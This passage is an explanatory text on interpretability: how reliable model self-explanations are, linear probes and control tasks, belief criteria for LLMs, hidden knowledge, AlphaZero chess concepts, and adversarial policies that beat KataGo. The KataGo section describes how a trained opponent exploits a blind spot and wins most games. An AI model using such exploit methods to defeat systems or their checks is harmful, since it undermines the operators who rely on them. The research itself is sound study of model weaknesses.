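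In another experiment, people memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", which made them more likely to name Tide when asked for a brand of detergent. They said they chose it because it was the best-known brand, or because their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often don't observe the causes of their behaviour, but pick a cause that seems plausible. As evidence, they noted that people who had only heard about a situation tended to suggest the same causes as those who had been in it.

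These results are a good reason not to treat a false self-explanation as proof of ignorance, but they do not make the explanation better evidence. If anything, they extend the problem to language models, because models learn to explain from text written by people, who were often guessing about themselves.

Researchers can check models more thoroughly than they can check people. Young ran a version of the stockings experiment 5,976 times, moving a wrong answer to the top of the list. The models switched to it in only 186 runs, about 3 per cent.

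Mayne and colleagues applied the comparison with outsiders to models and found that other models' explanations were about nine tenths as useful for prediction as a model's own. Most of what a model says about itself could therefore have come from a well-informed guess, as Nisbett and Wilson would have expected. The remaining tenth is evidence that models have some access to how they reach their answers.

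## Knowledge that explanation requests miss

Even a perfectly accurate explanation answers only the question asked. If a network knows something that nobody thinks to ask about, its answers to other questions may not reveal it.

Testing a program's behaviour has the same limit, even for simple facts. To answer the earlier question of whether a program that plays Minetest knows that a pickaxe is a tool, we could check that it never tries to stack any kind of pickaxe, and do the same for every other property of tools. But the program might behave differently at night or with a full inventory, and someone would have to think of testing those conditions. However many tests one program passes, another could pass the same ones and fail the next. A pass may also mean little, because a program that never tries to stack pickaxes may have had no reason to. A finite set of tests can answer the question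 only if we assume something about which mistakes the program could make, as teachers do with pupils.

Researchers can instead look for the fact inside the network by matching its internal states to the categories in the game's code, usually with a probe.

### How to train a probe

Training a probe takes four steps:

1. Run the network on many inputs and record its activations at a chosen layer.
2. Label each recording with the right answer to a yes-or-no question.
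3. Fit a small classifier that predicts the labels from the activations, leaving the network's own weights alone.
4. Test the classifier on recordings it has not seen.

The classifier is usually linear. It multiplies each activation in the list h by a number from a fitted list v, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(v·h + b))

If the activations are 2 and 1, the v-values are 1.5 and −1, and b is −1, then the total is 1 and the probability of "yes" is about 0.73.

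Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, counted a program as knowing a fact if a linear probe could read the fact from the program's internal state with enough accuracy. They trained the programs to play Capture the Flag, a team game in a 3D world, from the screen image and the points scored. They wrote 40 questions, such as "Do I have the flag?", and applied them to the past, present and future to get 200 yes-or-no facts. The game engine supplied the right answers for 4.5 million situations.

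One of the facts was whether both flags were lying away from their bases. The probe scored 0.91 for the best program and 0.70 for one trained by a simpler method, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Probing at different stages of training also showed that the program learned about its own base first, then the opponent's base and picking up the flag, and only later about its teammate's situation. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) repeats the analysis on simulated footballers with 44 facts about the state of the game.

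This definition makes knowledge measurable, but someone has to decide how much accuracy is enough. It also covers only the facts on the list.

### Whether the probe learned the fact itself

A probe can score well without revealing much about the network. Suppose we train one to tell whether a city is a capital, using a language model's activations for the city's name. The activations almost certainly identify the name. If the same cities appear in the training and test sentences, the probe could memorise which names are labelled "yes", and the knowledge of which cities are capitals would be in the probe.

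Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking a probe against a **control task**. They give each word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears, and train the same kind of probe to predict it. No pattern in language explains these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. The probe's **selectivity** is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

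They tested probes that identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe was barely more accurate than the linear one on the real task, but it could memorise almost any labels. Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the network. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They may have been more accurate on the first layer only because it made individual words easier to recognise.

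*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) applies the idea to geography by shuffling the right answers among the inputs. For numerical answers it uses

error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task / error on the control task)

If a probe misplaced cities by 500 kilometres on average, and by 2,000 when trained on shuffled locations, the error reduction would be 0.75.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether accuracy on random labels measures only the probe. Its probe reached 74 per cent on a control task with such labels. By that measure it was the least selective of the probes compared, but other tests suggested the opposite. This may be because activations that clearly identify each word make any labels easier to memorise, in which case the control score partly reflects the network.

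A control also has to test for the particular shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's written reasoning will help it solve a task. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting where a state came from. The paper therefore shuffles the labels among states from the same position. All 50 of its main probes beat this control, which suggests they detected more than position.

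### Four conditions for a belief

A selective probe shows that information is present in a network, but the network may not use it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling an internal state a belief. Each is a matter of degree. For a probe meant to read whether the Maputo model takes a sentence to be true, they would work like this:

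- **Accuracy:** the probe is mostly right about facts the model should have learned. It reads "true" for "Maputo is the capital of Mozambique" and "false" for the same sentence about Beira.
- **Coherence:** its readings fit together. It reads "false" for "Maputo is not the capital of Mozambique", and rewording a sentence makes no difference.
- **Uniformity:** the same probe works on other subjects, such as which of two numbers is larger.
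- **Use:** the model relies on the state when it produces text. If researchers alter the state so that the probe reads "false", the model should stop recommending Maputo to someone who wants to visit Mozambique's government.

Accuracy is not enough to show that a probe detects truth, because many other properties coincide with truth on any list of settled facts, including being easy to verify online. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested a probe that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had designed and trained on sentences without negations. On common facts, its accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent when the test included sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy fell even when the probe had some training on other negated sentences, which showed that it had not detected truth.

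Researchers can test coherence without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model shouldn't believe it is both even and odd. However, the beliefs of most Westerners could be just as coherent as the truth, so a coherent probe might be detecting those beliefs instead.

Weak evidence against uniformity comes from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found that the pattern separating true from false statements about cities seemed to differ between positive and negated statements. The Maputo model might therefore represent truth in several ways, with no single state for a probe to read. Herrmann and Levinstein require uniformity mainly because it makes a representation useful to people, and they expect better methods to find more of it.

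Whether a model uses a belief is hard to test because we rarely know what the model would do with it. True beliefs would help a model whether it was trying to inform us or deceive us. The test was easier for the Othello network, since changing its representation of the board should change its moves.

Training a probe and testing its accuracy both require known answers. To trust a probe on disputed questions, such as those in economics, we would have to rely on uniformity, which is the condition we have evidence against.

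### Facts a model encodes but does not state

Probes can find knowledge that a model's answers leave out, as the classifier did in the earlier study by Gekhman and colleagues. The researchers call knowledge **hidden** when the internal score exceeds every score available from the output by a clear margin.

One of their questions asked which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW has an engine with the same name. There were two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Google's Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and its output probabilities ranked only three pairs correctly. When Gemma was asked whether each answer was true, the probability it gave to "True" ranked five pairs correctly. The classifier ranked all eight correctly, although Gemma never produced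 "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

Much of this knowledge is hard to draw out by asking the model again. Across three models, the default answer was right 21.2 per cent of the time. Sampling 1,000 answers and choosing the one the classifier ranked highest raised this to 23.7 per cent. When the researchers added the correct answer to the candidates if the model had not produced it, accuracy rose to 32.0 per cent.

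The study's definition calls for several wordings of each question, but the researchers used only one to save computation. They also did not test related facts, so a model could count as having perfect knowledge that Maputo is the capital of Mozambique without knowing that Maputo is in Mozambique.

More recent work suggests that simple probes can find some of the knowledge that a model's answers don't reveal. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small language model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. The conclusion followed in half the cases, but the model answered "YES" every time, so its answers gave no sign that it could tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. A linear probe scored 0.96 at telling them apart, even on forms of argument that the probe had not been trained on.

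The researchers then looked at the scores the model gave to "YES" and "NO" just before it answered. Suppose "YES" leads by about 5 points when the conclusion is valid and by about 3 when it isn't. The model outputs "YES" in both cases, but a cutoff of 4 points would separate them. The real scores followed much the same pattern. The size of the lead distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.89, and moving the cutoff raised the model's accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect. In a larger model, the probe scored only 0.008 higher than the lead.

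A shifted cutoff cannot explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, because their measure depends only on how the answers are ranked. A finding by Villuri and colleagues is a bigger problem for those results. When models wrote their own answers to questions, ten simple features of the answer's text predicted whether it was correct at least as well as probes did. Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question, which rules out clues about how hard the question is but not clues in the answers.

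Probes may also rely on clues in the question. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Probes that read a different model's activations did about as well as probes that read the model's own. A probe that correctly predicts that a model will answer "Maputo" may therefore have detected only that the question is easy.

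But the models were right or wrong together on about 80 per cent of factual questions, which could have hidden any private information. When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5 per cent on factual questions and none in mathematics. This fits the idea that each model has its own memory for facts, while what makes a mathematical problem hard is much the same for all of them.

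### Chess ideas without names

All these probes needed questions with known answers. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked instead for ideas that chess players had no words for. They studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and, like KataGo, combines a network with a search. They defined a concept as a "unit of knowledge" and required that a player could learn it and use it to play better.

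In each position, the search prefers one line of play and rejects others. The team assumed that a concept explains the preference, and looked for a list of numbers v such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the network's activations along the preferred line and z⁻ is its activations along a rejected one. In other words, the preferred line contains more of the concept. (The inequality is reversed if AlphaZero is trying to avoid something.) Of the lists that met this condition, they took the one whose numbers had the smallest total size, to leave out anything irrelevant.

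This produced many candidate concepts. The team first tried to teach each one to an earlier version of AlphaZero, using positions that illustrated it, and discarded the 97.6 per cent that failed this test. They then discarded 27.1 per cent of the rest because activations from human games could account for them well enough. Together, the two filters would leave 17 or 18 out of 1,000 candidates.

Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

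| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but each percentage comes from only 12 or 16 puzzles, and the fourth player got only one more puzzle right. Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The new puzzles may also have been easier, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge.

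In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on its natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward to provoke a pawn move, then brought it back to that square. The pawn move weakened Black's king, and in one continuation this allowed White to give up the queen and still come out ahead. The grandmaster called the idea "clever". This player had solved none of the four puzzles on that concept beforehand and two of four new ones afterwards. Another player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about preferring space to material, but not in a later puzzle on the same concept.

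An explanation request would probably not have uncovered these ideas. AlphaZero has no language, and nobody could have asked about a concept they hadn't noticed. The grandmasters learned from examples and could then describe in their own words what a move achieved. The experiment is good evidence that people can learn some of the things that AlphaZero knows and they don't. It is much weaker evidence that they can learn the concepts that the filters removed, because the team kept the ones that seemed easiest to teach.

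### Groups that Go programs misjudge

Ordinary questions can also lead people to credit a program with too much knowledge, as happened with KataGo before the cyclic attack. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) examined KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning against the opponent they had trained to beat it. The estimate was typically above 99 per cent for most of the game, and it often collapsed only one move before the opponent captured the ring.

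Amateurs could beat the opponent at Go, yet it won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at a search setting that makes KataGo far stronger than any human. It still won 72 per cent when KataGo searched so much that each move could take over an hour on a good home computer. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program. He even won after giving the program nine extra stones, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to win.

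A probe might not have revealed the weakness either. Suppose we train one on ordinary games to detect whether KataGo takes a group to be alive. The probe could be accurate on every test position and still output "alive" for a doomed ring, which would correctly report KataGo's false belief. We would notice KataGo's mistake only if someone included a ring in the test.

Wang and colleagues found traces of the problem in KataGo's activations. They compared two boards that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring on one board. The activations were fairly similar at layer 25, but a small group differed sharply at layer 26. Retraining KataGo against the attack changed the same group. However, the researchers knew which boards to compare only because they had already learned of the problem from the attack.

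Retraining has not removed the weakness. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original opponent then almost stopped winning, but after further training the opponent won 47 per cent of games against a retrained KataGo. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, a new version of the attack won 65 per cent of games against a network from December 2023, and another, which used a larger, oblong ring, won 56 per cent against a network from May 2024. KataGo has changed a lot since then, so these figures may not apply to its current networks. But they show that passing tests based on one kind of ring was poor evidence that KataGo understood rings in general.

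### Concepts that no person could follow

The grandmasters could follow AlphaZero's ideas once they saw them, but some networks may use concepts that nobody can follow. Suppose physicists had not discovered general relativity and mathematicians lacked the tools to state it, but a network arrived at the theory by learning to predict the motion of the planets. Even a perfect method for extracting what the network had learned would return something that nobody understood, because nobody could translate the network's ontology into their own.

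The physicists could still test the network's predictions, and in time they might develop the missing mathematics, as people did in our world. But an explanation request depends on someone who can judge the answer, and nobody could do that until the mathematics had been developed.

Probes would not solve this problem, because they also depend on questions people choose in advance. Jaderberg and colleagues could find only the 200 facts on their list, and nobody can label examples of curved spacetime without already having the idea. A probe is in one respect more limited than an explanation request, because it returns only a probability and cannot reveal anything nobody asked about.

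Schut and colleagues partly avoided choosing questions in advance, because AlphaZero's search, rather than a person, determined which lines of play contained more of a concept. Other methods find patterns in activations without labels, but someone still has to work out what each pattern means.

Wang and colleagues needed even fewer prior ideas to find KataGo's weakness. They trained an opponent to win by any means and then studied how it won, so they did not have to suspect beforehand that rings were a problem. This worked because the rules of Go determine the winner. A language model's mistakes about Mozambique are harder to find this way, because someone has to know the right answers before an opponent can be rewarded for exposing the wrong ones.
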